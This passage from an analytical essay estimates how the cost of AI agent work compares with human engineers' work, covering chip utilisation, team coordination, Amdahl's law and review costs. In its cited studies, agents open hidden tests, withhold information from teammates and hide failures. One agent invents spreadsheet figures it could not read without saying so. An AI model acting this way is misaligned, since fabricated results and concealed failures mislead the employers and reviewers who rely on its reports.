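| Convention | Value of the machine | Break-even price per machine hour | R with baseline figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eder | $120,000 × 5 years × 5 = $3 million | $68 | 71 |
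| AI Impacts | $100 × 8,760 hours × 3 years = $2.6 million | $100 | 62.5 |
| Patel | $250,000 for one year | $29 | 14.3 |
| Patel, with the extra hours credited | $250,000 × 4.4 = $1.1 million for one year | $125 | 62.5 |

The totals in the second column cover five years, three years and one year, so they are less alike than they look. None of the three counts the extra hours twice, because each values a whole machine or a whole year of its time. Eder's factor is slightly above 4.4 because Eder compares the machine's hours with a person's productive hours rather than paid hours. AI Impacts used people's earnings, "very roughly" $100 an hour, rather than the cost of employing them, so adding taxes and benefits would raise its limit by about a quarter.

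Patel's figure, the lowest by far, suits a machine that is used only while people are working, and there is some evidence that this is common. The AI company Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or 12% of the hours in a week. If a company reserved a whole chip for one such user and left it idle the rest of the time, each useful hour would cost about $17 and R would be 7.4. In practice, customers share chips, so a chip can serve one person while another is asleep.

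### Chips that wait for work

A company that reserves chips pays for them whether or not it uses them. The price of a useful hour is therefore the hourly rent divided by the share of reserved hours in which the chip is in use.

Demand for computation follows people's working day even on research machines. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that during one week on a university cluster with 219 chips, researchers submitted most of their jobs between 10:00 and 12:00 and between 14:00 and 18:00. Average compute utilisation was 19.8%. Jobs queued at busy times because each group had a fixed quota, and the chips in that quota sat idle afterwards.

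Companies that answer users' requests need enough chips for the busiest moments. In a day of Microsoft traffic analysed in *ROSE* (2026), the busiest minute had 1.7 times as many requests as the average. A company with just enough chips for that minute would use 59% of its capacity on average, so a $2 chip-hour would cost $3.40 per useful hour and R would fall from 62.5 to 37.

One solution is to fill the gaps with work that can wait, such as processing documents. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that did this on 8,054 chips at the Chinese company Tencent. The software pauses the background work within a millisecond when a user's request arrives. It raised utilisation by 34.6%, saving the equivalent of 2,170 chips, and users waited less than 5% longer for the first token of an answer.

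Chips can also be unproductive while appearing to be in use. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, studied 40 million records of jobs on an Alibaba cluster and found that 52.7% never became ready to run, even though the machines had enough chips for them. In their simulation, such jobs held 44% of the cluster's chips. Admitting jobs in order of their predicted chance of becoming ready reduced that share to 27%.

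The lowest estimate of average utilisation is 5%, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. It comes from Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud computing and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Companies hold on to chips they are not using because replacements take a long time to arrive, which makes the shortage worse. At 5% utilisation, a useful hour would cost $40 and R would be about 3. The best-run organisation in the report reached 49% on its H200s.

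Idle time can also be counted twice. The utilisation of 0.21 for DeepSeek's service covers a full day of real traffic, so it already includes any idle time on the chips counted. SemiAnalysis' tests ran on busy chips, so their results need a correction for idle time. Large developers cannot easily avoid the cost of idle chips by renting less at night. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents most of its computation on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

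### Staff who wait, and work that comes and goes

Employers also pay engineers for time spent waiting, sometimes for the machine. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) includes screen recordings of developers working on 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but some of the time saved went to waiting for the AI's output, and they were idle somewhat more often. The tools are now old, but time spent waiting for newer ones still costs money. If an engineer loses six minutes for every hour that a machine works, the lost time costs $12.50, six times the baseline price of the machine hour.

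Hourly prices understate the cost of an employee when a company needs only a little work. A company that needs 100 hours of engineering a year would pay $2,700 at the Gemini post's hourly rate, but a full-time engineer costs $250,000 whether busy or not. Hiring a contractor would remove much of this difference, though contractors usually charge more per hour than employees earn.

### Hiring and training

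A company has to find each new engineer and teach them how the company works. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 106,100 openings a year for US software developers and testers over the next decade, of which only 18,500 come from employment growth. The other 87,600 would replace people who leave the occupation, over 4% of the workforce each year. Companies also have to replace developers who move to another employer, which these figures don't count.

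New employees also take time to become useful. According to Houck and colleagues, Microsoft aims for them to submit their first change to the company's code within seven days and their tenth within the following few weeks. One group of about 4,000 developers gave new hires a trivial first task so that they would set up their computers and learn the review process early. These new hires submitted their first change 30% sooner and made 23% more changes over their first year than a control group.

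Recruitment and the slow start probably raise R only modestly. If they cost half a year's W, or $125,000, and an engineer stays for four years, they add $31,250 a year, which raises R from 62.5 to about 70. They matter more for a company that needs many engineers at once, because it must go through both with each engineer, while it can start another copy of a trained model as soon as it has a free chip.

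But an engineer who has spent a year on a project remembers most of it the next day, while a new copy of a model has to reread the relevant parts of the company's code in each session, unless its developer has trained it on them or the company has kept good notes. Some of the money an employer saves on training therefore goes to this rereading, which makes up most of an agent's tokens.

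## Communication overhead and serial thinking

The formula for R assumes that workers' output adds up. On a single project, though, ten workers have to divide the task, tell each other what they have done and wait for each other's results, while one worker at ten times the speed does not have to.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now called Brooks's law. Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people who already know the project, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

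A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. That makes 10 pairs in a team of 5 and 1,225 in a team of 50. Suppose each pair needs ten minutes a week. Each person then spends 40 minutes a week talking in the team of 5 and more than eight hours, a fifth of a 40-hour week, in the team of 50. The total time left for work peaks at about 120 people, who each spend half their week talking. Beyond that size, each new member lowers the team's output.

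Real organisations divide a product into parts and give each part to a small group, so most of these pairs do not need to communicate. The Microsoft developers in the *Time Warp* survey spent only about 12% of their time on meetings and other communication. That share excludes some of the time lost by working together, such as time spent redoing work after a misunderstanding.

AI tools may increase communication overhead. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which agents raise each engineer's output, which gives colleagues more work to integrate with their own. It predicts that companies will move to smaller teams, and that 5 engineers with the best agents can match 50 without any. The smaller team would also have only 10 pairs of engineers to coordinate, compared with 1,225 in the larger one. The prediction is based on the model's assumptions, not on measurements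 of real teams.

### What machine teams spend on coordination

Copies of a model have two advantages over a human team. They can all start from the same text, so the tenth copy has as much information about the project as the first. And when one copy writes to a shared file, the others can read it within seconds. But once the copies start on different tasks, each one has information that the others lack. Sharing that information uses tokens, both for the copy that writes it and for every copy that reads it.

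In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged the messages and file operations in 1,902 runs, most of them by teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents writing small Python programs. In one task, each agent held part of the specification for a single function. Teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6, 29 and 71 messages, but each team size passed the tests in all ten of its runs. Half the agents in the teams of eight had no part of the specification, and they sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

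The number of messages at first grew almost as fast as the number of pairs of agents, but much of that growth came from an early round of introductions, and the growth stopped in larger teams. On a chain of sixteen processing steps, which gave every agent some work, teams of 4, 8 and 16 sent 21, 47 and 47 messages. The largest teams mostly broadcast their messages instead of writing to one agent at a time. Brooks's count of pairs is therefore an upper limit for agents, as it is for people.

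Shared files can be cheaper than messages. When Destefanis and Aste made teams of eight agents coordinate only through files, output tokens fell by about 42% on a task with a divided specification, which cut their cost from roughly $4.30 to $2.50 per run at API prices. The files-only rule raised output tokens by 10% on a chain where each agent's output was already the next agent's input. Agents read far more tokens than they wrote. Without the rule, a team of eight processed about 10.5 million tokens per run, mostly repeated text, to produce one function.

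Dividing the work can also create errors that a single worker would avoid. Teams of two and four completed an eight-step invoice calculation in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed every time. They had to decide whether to round the figures at each step or only at the end, and the decision fell between the agents responsible for steps seven and eight. The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs without agreeing. In the smaller teams, one agent did both steps. (Agents in these runs could open the hidden tests, and often did, so the success rates may be too high, but that makes the ten failures more striking.)

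Agents also don't always share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping. Several capable models withheld information. Models that had failed to cooperate did better when given small incentives to share, so this loss may be easier to fix than the overhead of reading and writing messages.

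Larger teams also cost more in two other experiments. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimum, but the total tokens an employer pays for kept rising with team size. Eight agents could be worth the extra cost if they produced a much better application than one, but this part of the experiment did not measure that. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), raising the maximum number of agents from two to eight increased the cost of writing 16 Python libraries from $199 to $429, and the work still took about 13 hours.

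### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

A team of agents may do better than a single agent only because it uses more computation, so a fair comparison gives both the same computing budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program combines their answers. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and in a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks it. A hybrid team has a central agent but also lets the others talk directly to each other. The table shows the share of tasks each completed, averaged across models.

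| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% | 60% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% | 51% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Average of all six task sets | 47% | 37% | 48% | 46% | 45% |
| Successes per token, relative to a single agent | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

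The financial questions divided naturally, since one agent could read the news about a merger while another read official filings and a third examined the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, which did not divide naturally, a single agent crafted an object in three turns by looking up the recipe and arranging the materials. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary, and used much of its budget on messages.

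Software fell between these extremes, with every kind of team doing slightly worse than the single agent. Each model attempted only 20 software tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Across all the task sets, teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. If this holds for newer models, teams will become less useful as models improve. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), states this conclusion in its title.

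The bottom row of the table matters most for a cost ratio. A single agent completed 1.6 to 5 times as many tasks per token as teams did. Teams and single agents had equal budgets for reasoning, so the teams' extra tokens presumably went to writing and rereading messages. The ratios are more useful than the absolute figures, because Kim and colleagues report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for a single agent, which cannot be literally true when each attempt uses about 4,800 tokens.

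They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures create, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The share of tasks that end in failure rises much less, from 53% for single agents to 63% for independent teams, a factor of about 1.2.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found a similar result for questions that require combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens for thinking, a single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average, while five kinds of team answered 33.3% to 38.8% correctly. With 10,000 tokens, the best team nearly matched the single agent, which scored 42.6% against 38.7% to 42.3% for the teams.

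Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that the first agent has read and worked out, and M the message it sends to the next agent. The agent produces M from C alone, so

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. This guarantees that an ideal single agent does at least as well as the team, but real models use long or confusing texts imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team that worked through the problem in stages did better than the single agent.

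### When a team is worth the extra cost

A team can still be the right choice if it achieves something a single agent cannot. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) gave each agent its own copy of the code and had a manager agent combine the results. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a manager and four engineer agents scored 59.1 on a test of writing Python libraries, compared with 53.1 for a single agent. The team cost 4.3 times as much and took 2.3 times as long. Across three models and two sets of tasks, teams always scored higher than single agents, but they cost 1.7 to 4.3 times as much and never finished sooner.

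Doubling the single agent's maximum number of steps from 100 to 200 raised its score only slightly at best, and sometimes lowered it. An employer who needs the team's higher score may therefore have to pay for the team, even though each point costs more.

Research divides more easily than programming. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task, which agents could easily split up, was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Anthropic notes that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel. It also reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team costs nearly four times as much as a single agent.

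### Amdahl's law

Even a team that communicates perfectly cannot do everything at once, because some steps need the results of others. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share s of the work has to happen strictly in order and n workers divide the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n).

If a project takes one worker 100 days, 20 of them on steps that must be done in sequence, ten workers need 20 days for those steps and 80/10 = 8 days for the rest. They finish in 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast. A thousand workers need just over 20 days. Adding workers can't reduce the total below 20 days, so the largest possible speedup is fivefold. One worker at ten times the speed finishes in 10 days.

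Amdahl's law limits how quickly the project can finish but does not necessarily raise the cost. The project contains 100 days of work in every case, and a customer who pays by the token pays for 100 days. But a company that reserves ten chips for the whole project pays for 280 chip-days, because nine of the chips sit idle while one runs the ordered steps.

### The parallelisation penalty

Amdahl's law ignores the time that workers spend talking, duplicating each other's work and fixing mismatched parts. Economists who study research often combine all such losses in one exponent, written λ. If N workers of equal speed share a project,

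output ∝ N^λ.

When λ is 1, the workers' outputs add up, as the baseline assumes. When λ is lower, each additional worker contributes less than the one before, and the lost output is the parallelisation penalty. The table shows this penalty for two illustrative values of λ.

| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of 1,000 copies, compared with one | 126 times | 16 times |
| Average output per copy | 12.6% | 1.6% |
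| Copies needed for 1,000 times the output | 19,000 | 32 million |

A single worker at 1,000 times the speed would produce 1,000 times the output for any λ. The value of λ should be close to 1 for answering unrelated customer requests and much lower for designing a new system whose parts all depend on each other.

### How fast a model thinks

If one fast worker is worth more than many slow ones, a machine's thinking speed matters as well as its total output. Clock speed seems an obvious measure of thinking speed. A chip runs at about a billion cycles a second, while synapses typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, which suggests that machines think at least ten million times faster than people.

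Ege Erdil argues against this comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A model does nothing useful in a single clock cycle. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. The time for one token is therefore about

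200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which allows 50 tokens a second. A chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but none of them gets an answer any faster. Compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 8.4 tokens a second for human thought, 50 tokens a second is about six times human speed.

An engineer who works on AI chips replied that a designer could build a separate multiplication circuit for every parameter of a model, just as the brain has a separate synapse for every connection. The engineer calculated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon for a model with 175 billion parameters, and that it could run a million times faster than the brain. Erdil answered that signals would take too long to cross a machine that large. The engineer thought that many smaller chips, each working on part of a layer, would solve this. But the engineer accepted that slower,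 shared hardware earns far more for the same silicon and electricity, which matters more for a comparison of costs than whether the machine is possible.

Another commenter objected that whenever computers can do a task at all, they do it far faster than people. Erdil replied that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. He added that the speed advantage shrinks for harder tasks. Computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but at 50 tokens a second a language model writes only about 20 times faster than a person types.

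Erdil therefore prefers to compare total computation. This avoids the mistake about clock speed, but it depends on the uncertain estimate of F and can't be used to predict how soon a machine will finish a task. His figure of 50 tokens a second is out of date. The test on eight B200s that SemiAnalysis reported reached 494 tokens a second, about 59 times human thinking speed, but the chips served only one request at a time.

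### Trading copies for speed

The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 puts numbers on this choice. By the end of 2027, it expects a leading AI company to run about a million copies of its best model at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computation. (A more detailed table in the forecast gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second.)

Its example uses a model with 10 trillion parameters and 1,000 specialised chips projected to exist by 2027. The company can put one copy of the parameters on each chip and let hundreds of agents share it, or spread the parameters over ten chips to serve only ten agents.

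| | Many slow agents | Few fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per set of parameters | 1 | 10 |
| Agents sharing each set | 440 | 10 |
| Agents in total | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each agent | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

For each token, a chip in the slow arrangement reads 5 terabytes of parameters and about 11 terabytes of stored text for its 440 agents. At 720 terabytes a second, it can do this 45 times a second. In the fast arrangement, ten chips split 5.3 terabytes between them and can read it about 1,350 times a second, unless the connections between the chips slow them down.

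Making each agent 30 times faster cuts total token output by a factor of about 15, so each token costs 15 times as much. Whether this is worthwhile depends on λ. If an agent's output is proportional to its speed, the fast arrangement produces 30 / 440^λ times as much as the slow one. The two are equal when λ is about 0.56. With λ = 0.7, the slow agents produce 2.4 times as much, and with λ = 0.4, the fast ones produce 2.6 times as much. The forecast assumes a roughly even preference for copies and speed in 2027, then a shift towards speed as extra copies become less useful.

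On existing chips, faster output for each user costs more per token. In SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek R1, guaranteeing each user 50 tokens a second required smaller batches than running the chip at its highest total output. This made each token about 3 times as expensive on an H200 and 9 times as expensive on a B300.

The parallelisation penalty reduces the output of the million fast copies but increases the number of people needed to match it. Without the penalty, multiplying copies by speed gives the work of 50 million people. With λ = 0.7, the copies produce only about 800,000 times as much as one person, but a human workforce would suffer the same penalty, so matching them would take about 270 million people. With λ = 0.4, it would take 18 billion, more than the world's population. Speed is so valuable here because it raises output without adding workers who have to coordinate.

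However, faster thinking doesn't speed up every part of a project. If a fifth of a project's time goes on tests and experiments that take equally long for everyone, then by Amdahl's law a worker who thinks 50 times faster finishes the project only 4.6 times as fast. AI 2027 allows for this by raising the share of the company's computation that goes to research experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027.

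### The effect on the cost ratio

The effect of these losses on R depends on how the employer uses the cheaper labour. If a company replaces 50 engineers with 50 copies that work at the same speed for the same hours, both teams have the same parallelisation penalty, so it cancels out and R stays at 62.5.

The penalty matters when the company spends the savings on more copies. One engineer's $250,000 rents 14.3 chips for a year, and each chip works 4.4 times as many hours as the engineer. The longer hours cause no penalty, because work done at night can build on work done during the day. The penalty applies only to the number of copies, so the machines produce 4.4 × 14.3^λ times as much as the engineer. This ratio, R, is 28 with λ = 0.7 and 13 with λ = 0.4.

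The penalty can also raise R. Ten chips running all year supply as many hours as 44 engineers, but there are only ten of them to coordinate. The chips produce 1.6 times as much as the engineers with λ = 0.7, which raises R to 97, and 2.4 times as much with λ = 0.4, which raises R to 152. This assumes the chips have useful work all night and don't have to wait for people.

The other losses apply to the baseline as follows.

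| Loss | Effect on R = 62.5 | When it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| A machine team completes 1.6 to 5 times fewer tasks per token | Falls to between 39 and 12.5 | Partly, if the job would also need a human team |
| Ten reserved chips wait during ordered steps that make up 20% of the work | Falls to 22 | If ten engineers would also wait on full pay |
| Each agent runs 30 times faster at 15 times the price per token | Falls to about 4 | Never, because no employer can buy a person who thinks 30 times faster |

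The cancellation in the first row is partial because communication takes a larger share of a machine team's budget. If engineers spend 12% of their time on communication, each hour of their other work costs 1.14 times as much, while communication raises the machine team's cost per task by a factor of 1.6 to 5. A forecaster who excludes meetings from the productive share e should also count the machine team's coordination tokens, or the comparison will understate the machine team's cost.

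These corrections overlap, so multiplying them all would make R too low. An estimate of λ based on the output of real teams already includes the effort they lose to communication and waiting. For a job that one agent can do alone, none of the team corrections applies, and the employer has to pay for extra speed only if the result is urgent.

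## What a finished task costs, including failures and human review

The cost ratio R compares an hour of machine work with an hour of human work. A better comparison uses the cost of an accepted result, meaning a piece of work good enough to use, because an employer wants results rather than hours. A company that needs a bug fixed pays for every attempt, including the ones that fail, and then pays somebody to check that the bug is gone.

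### The cost of an accepted result

Take a task that an engineer would finish in an hour, at a cost of H. Three more inputs give the machine's cost for the same result:

- k is the number of machine hours one attempt uses for each human hour of the task.
- q is the success rate, the share of attempts that produce an acceptable result.
- v is the human time that review and correction take for each accepted result, as a share of the time a person would need to do the whole task.

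If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an accepted result takes 1/q attempts on average. It therefore costs

C = M × k / q + v × H.

The machine is cheaper when C is less than H, which means that M × k / q has to be less than (1 − v) × H. Dividing both sides by M and by (1 − v) gives the break-even condition:

R > k / (q × (1 − v)).

Suppose an attempt takes one machine hour per human hour, half the attempts fail, and review takes 30% of the time the task would have taken a person. Then k = 1, q = 0.5 and v = 0.3, so R must exceed 1 / (0.5 × 0.7), or about 2.9, which is far below the baseline of 62.5.

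Failures and review reduce the saving to much less than a factor of 62.5. At the baseline prices, the two attempts cost $4 and the review costs $37.50, so an hour of accepted work costs $41.50, about a third of what the engineer costs. The table repeats the calculation for other prices of a machine hour. The $6 price comes from METR's tests of language models, and $18 and $45 are the API prices of an agent running a top model.

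| Price of a machine hour | R | Cost of an accepted hour | Human cost divided by machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 2.8 | $127.50 | 0.98 |
| $18 | 6.9 | $73.50 | 1.7 |
| $6 | 21 | $49.50 | 2.5 |
| $2 | 62.5 | $41.50 | 3.0 |
| Free | No limit | $37.50 | 3.3 |

Even if computation were free, the employer would still pay v × H for the review, so the machine can never be more than 1/v times cheaper. Amdahl's law limits the speed of a project for the same reason: one part of the job doesn't shrink. In the baseline, free computation would lower the cost of an accepted hour by 10%, while halving the review time would lower it by 45%.

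Review can be very cheap when automatic tests do most of it. If the tests catch the failures and a person spends about a minute on each accepted hour of work, v is 0.02 and the machine is 19 times cheaper. Writing the tests adds to the cost unless the company already has them for its human engineers. Human engineers' work also needs review, so v should include only the time that the machine's work adds.

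### Failed attempts need review too

A reviewer often can't tell that an attempt has failed without reading it. Let r be the review time per attempt, again as a share of the task's length. An accepted result takes 1/q attempts, so v = r/q, and the break-even condition becomes

R > k / (q − r).

With r = 0.15, or nine minutes for an hour-long task, and q = 0.5, v is 0.3 and the threshold is 2.9, as before. If q falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 20. If q falls below 0.15, reviewing rejected work takes more time than accepted work saves, so using the machine costs more than human labour even if the computation is free.

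Retrying helps only if a task that failed once can succeed on a later attempt. A success rate of 50% could mean that every task has an even chance on each attempt, or that the model always completes half the tasks and never the others. In the second case, further attempts waste money, and the employer should give the failed tasks to a person after one attempt. The average cost per task is then $83.25, made up of $2 for the machine, $18.75 for the review and $62.50 for an engineer to do the failed half. This is about twice the $41.50 that retrying would cost if every attempt had an even chance.

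The threshold for R is the same in both cases. An attempt is worth making if the expected saving, q × H, exceeds the cost of making and reviewing it. What the employer does after a failure affects the size of the saving but not whether the first attempt was worth making.

The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes that the reviewer misses. A wrong figure may cost nothing in a draft but could cost more than the whole project in a bridge design, so an employer may reasonably insist on a v close to 1 for some work.

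### The same rule in a model of AI adoption

Economists use almost the same condition to predict which tasks companies will automate. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models production as many tasks, each of which takes one hour of hired labour. AI can do a task with some amount of computation, including retries, plus v hours of human review and correction. Both methods must deliver the same acceptable result, and the company uses whichever costs less.

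The result is a cutoff. In the notation used here, AI does every task for which

k / q < R × (1 − v).

This is the break-even condition rearranged. With R = 62.5 and v = 0.3, the cutoff is about 44, so a company would use the machine for tasks that need up to about 44 machine hours for each accepted human hour. Doubling R doubles the cutoff, but the number of tasks this adds depends on how many lie between the old cutoff and the new one.

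If AI takes over a share a of the tasks, human labour per unit of product falls from 1 hour to 1 − (1 − v) × a. With v = 0.3, automating half the tasks leaves 0.65 hours and automating all of them leaves 0.3, the same minimum as in the formula. Esposito and Zhang chose the value of v for their simulations instead of measuring it, and used the same value for every task. In practice, tasks that need many attempts probably also need more review, which would make the cutoff lower than 44. The model also assumes that companies have already set up the software and procedures for using AI. A company that hasn't must repay that investment from later savings.

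*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy as something a company buys. Good accuracy may be cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest option is often to have AI do part of the work and people the rest. Suppose, as in the baseline, that a machine completes 90% of tasks for $2 an hour and an engineer does the remainder. Raising the success rate to 99% saves 9% of the engineer's hourly cost of $125, or $11.25, so it is worthwhile only if the machine then costs less than $13.25 an hour. If the extra accuracy takes ten times as much computation, the machine costs $20 an hour, and it is cheaper to leave the last 10% to the engineer.

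Li and colleagues estimated the effect for 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate the work had to be. When each company had to pay for its own system, automation was economical for only about 11% of this work, measured by pay, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The share rose sharply when many companies could use the same system, and those that adopted it usually automated most of the task. Language models are closer to the second case, since developers sell the same model to millions of customers.

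### People and agents on the same sixteen tasks

Few experiments measure the cost of humans and AI agents on the same task. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, did so for 16 office tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and gave the same tasks to four agent systems, for a total of 48 human runs and 64 agent runs. The freelancers could use any tools, including AI.

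People charged an average of $24.79 per task. The researchers could estimate costs for only two of the agent systems, both built on the open-source program OpenHands. OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or 96.2% and 90.4% less than people charged. The agents also took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully.

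These are costs per attempt, though. They average over all the tasks, whether or not the agent succeeded, and exclude human review. A program checked each piece of work at several points, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. If half the attempts fail and review takes 30% of the human time, an accepted task costs $9.32 with GPT-4o and $12.22 with Claude Sonnet 4, and the saving falls from over 90% to between 51% and 62%.

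Skipping human review would have been risky because the agents often hid their failures. One agent could not read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. A reviewer who only checked that the spreadsheet looked sensible would have accepted them. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied and searched the web for other versions.

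The study also provides some evidence on v, because about a quarter of the freelancers used AI. Those who used it for particular steps were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it. Those who let it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Their v was therefore about 1.2, which no reduction in the price of computation could have offset. But the percentages imply that AI did the whole task in only about three of the 48 runs, and Wang and colleagues note that the people who relied on AI most heavily may have been less skilled at the task.

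A careful division of labour worked much better. An agent that had failed a data-analysis task because it could not navigate the folders succeeded once a person had collected the right files. Together they finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone, so the human share of the work was at most about 31%. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in this study, which should raise q. It is less clear whether v has fallen as much, since longer and more complicated work takes longer to check.

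### Costs near the limit of a model's ability

The success rate q and the computation per attempt k both depend on how hard the task is for the model. METR measures this with the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If models reach longer horizons only by using far more computation, their best results could be too expensive to be useful.

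Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this may be happening. He used a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew as its budget per task increased. He divided the budget at any point on a curve by the time horizon to get an hourly cost. For example, a $26 budget that gives a two-hour horizon works out at $13 an hour.

Each curve has a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and flattens out at higher budgets. Ord called the place where a 10% increase in cost adds only 1% to the horizon the saturation point. At their sweet spots, models cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of their abilities they cost much more:

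| Model | Length of task | Hourly cost | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

By this calculation, making the task 2.7 times longer made it 25 times more expensive for GPT-5, and half the attempts still failed. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He was puzzled by how expensive the OpenAI models looked. He warned that their true costs could be several times lower, because METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an older model.

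A detailed reply in 2026 used METR's records of individual attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it took the completed tasks with lengths close to the model's horizon and divided the cost of the tokens by the cost of a human doing the same task. The typical result for current leading models was about 3%, which corresponds to an R of about 33 before counting failures and review. The percentage did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. It also did not rise with task length, although this could be because models complete only the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

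The reply also tested how limits on employers' spending would affect the time horizons. It recalculated them, counting any attempt as a failure if it cost more than a set fraction of the human cost. Horizons since 2024 had doubled about every three months, both with no limit and with spending capped at 1/32 of human cost.

The two analyses disagree mainly because the budget in METR's chart is the most a model may spend on one task, and most tasks cost far less. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of every length. When the budget rises above $10, GPT-5 starts to finish some tasks that take people between 4 and 16 hours. These successes raise the fitted horizon, even though the model was already completing shorter tasks for much less.

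Suppose a $10 budget gives a horizon of 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides $10 by 1.6 to get a cost of about $6 an hour. But GPT-5's successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, or about 80 cents an hour for a 1.6-hour task. The $10 was needed for the four-hour tasks, which works out to $2.50 an hour. Ord's method divides the price of a long task by the length of a shorter one, so the result is too high for both. Across the models in the reply, it gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than those of the median successful task.

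This is a strong objection to Ord's hourly figures. It also weakens his evidence for a rising trend, because the error varies so much between models. His figures still show how much an employer must be willing to spend on a single task to get the full horizon that METR reports.

The 3% figure has the opposite bias because it leaves out failures, and a failed attempt can cost more than a successful one if the model keeps going until its budget runs out. When the reply included failed attempts, the median cost rose for some of OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed little for most others, and there was still no upward trend. Each attempt's cost also had to be estimated from its total tokens, assuming that half were input and half output.

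This problem affects the result with the spending cap less, because the cap also limits what failures can cost. If half the attempts succeed and none costs more than 1/32 of the human price, the computation for each success costs at most 1/16 of that price, or about 6%. Adding review at v = 0.3 brings the total to about 36%. Five-sixths of that total is human labour, and even if the token cost were wrong by a factor of two or three, the machine would still be cheaper.

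### Why long tasks are harder to make pay

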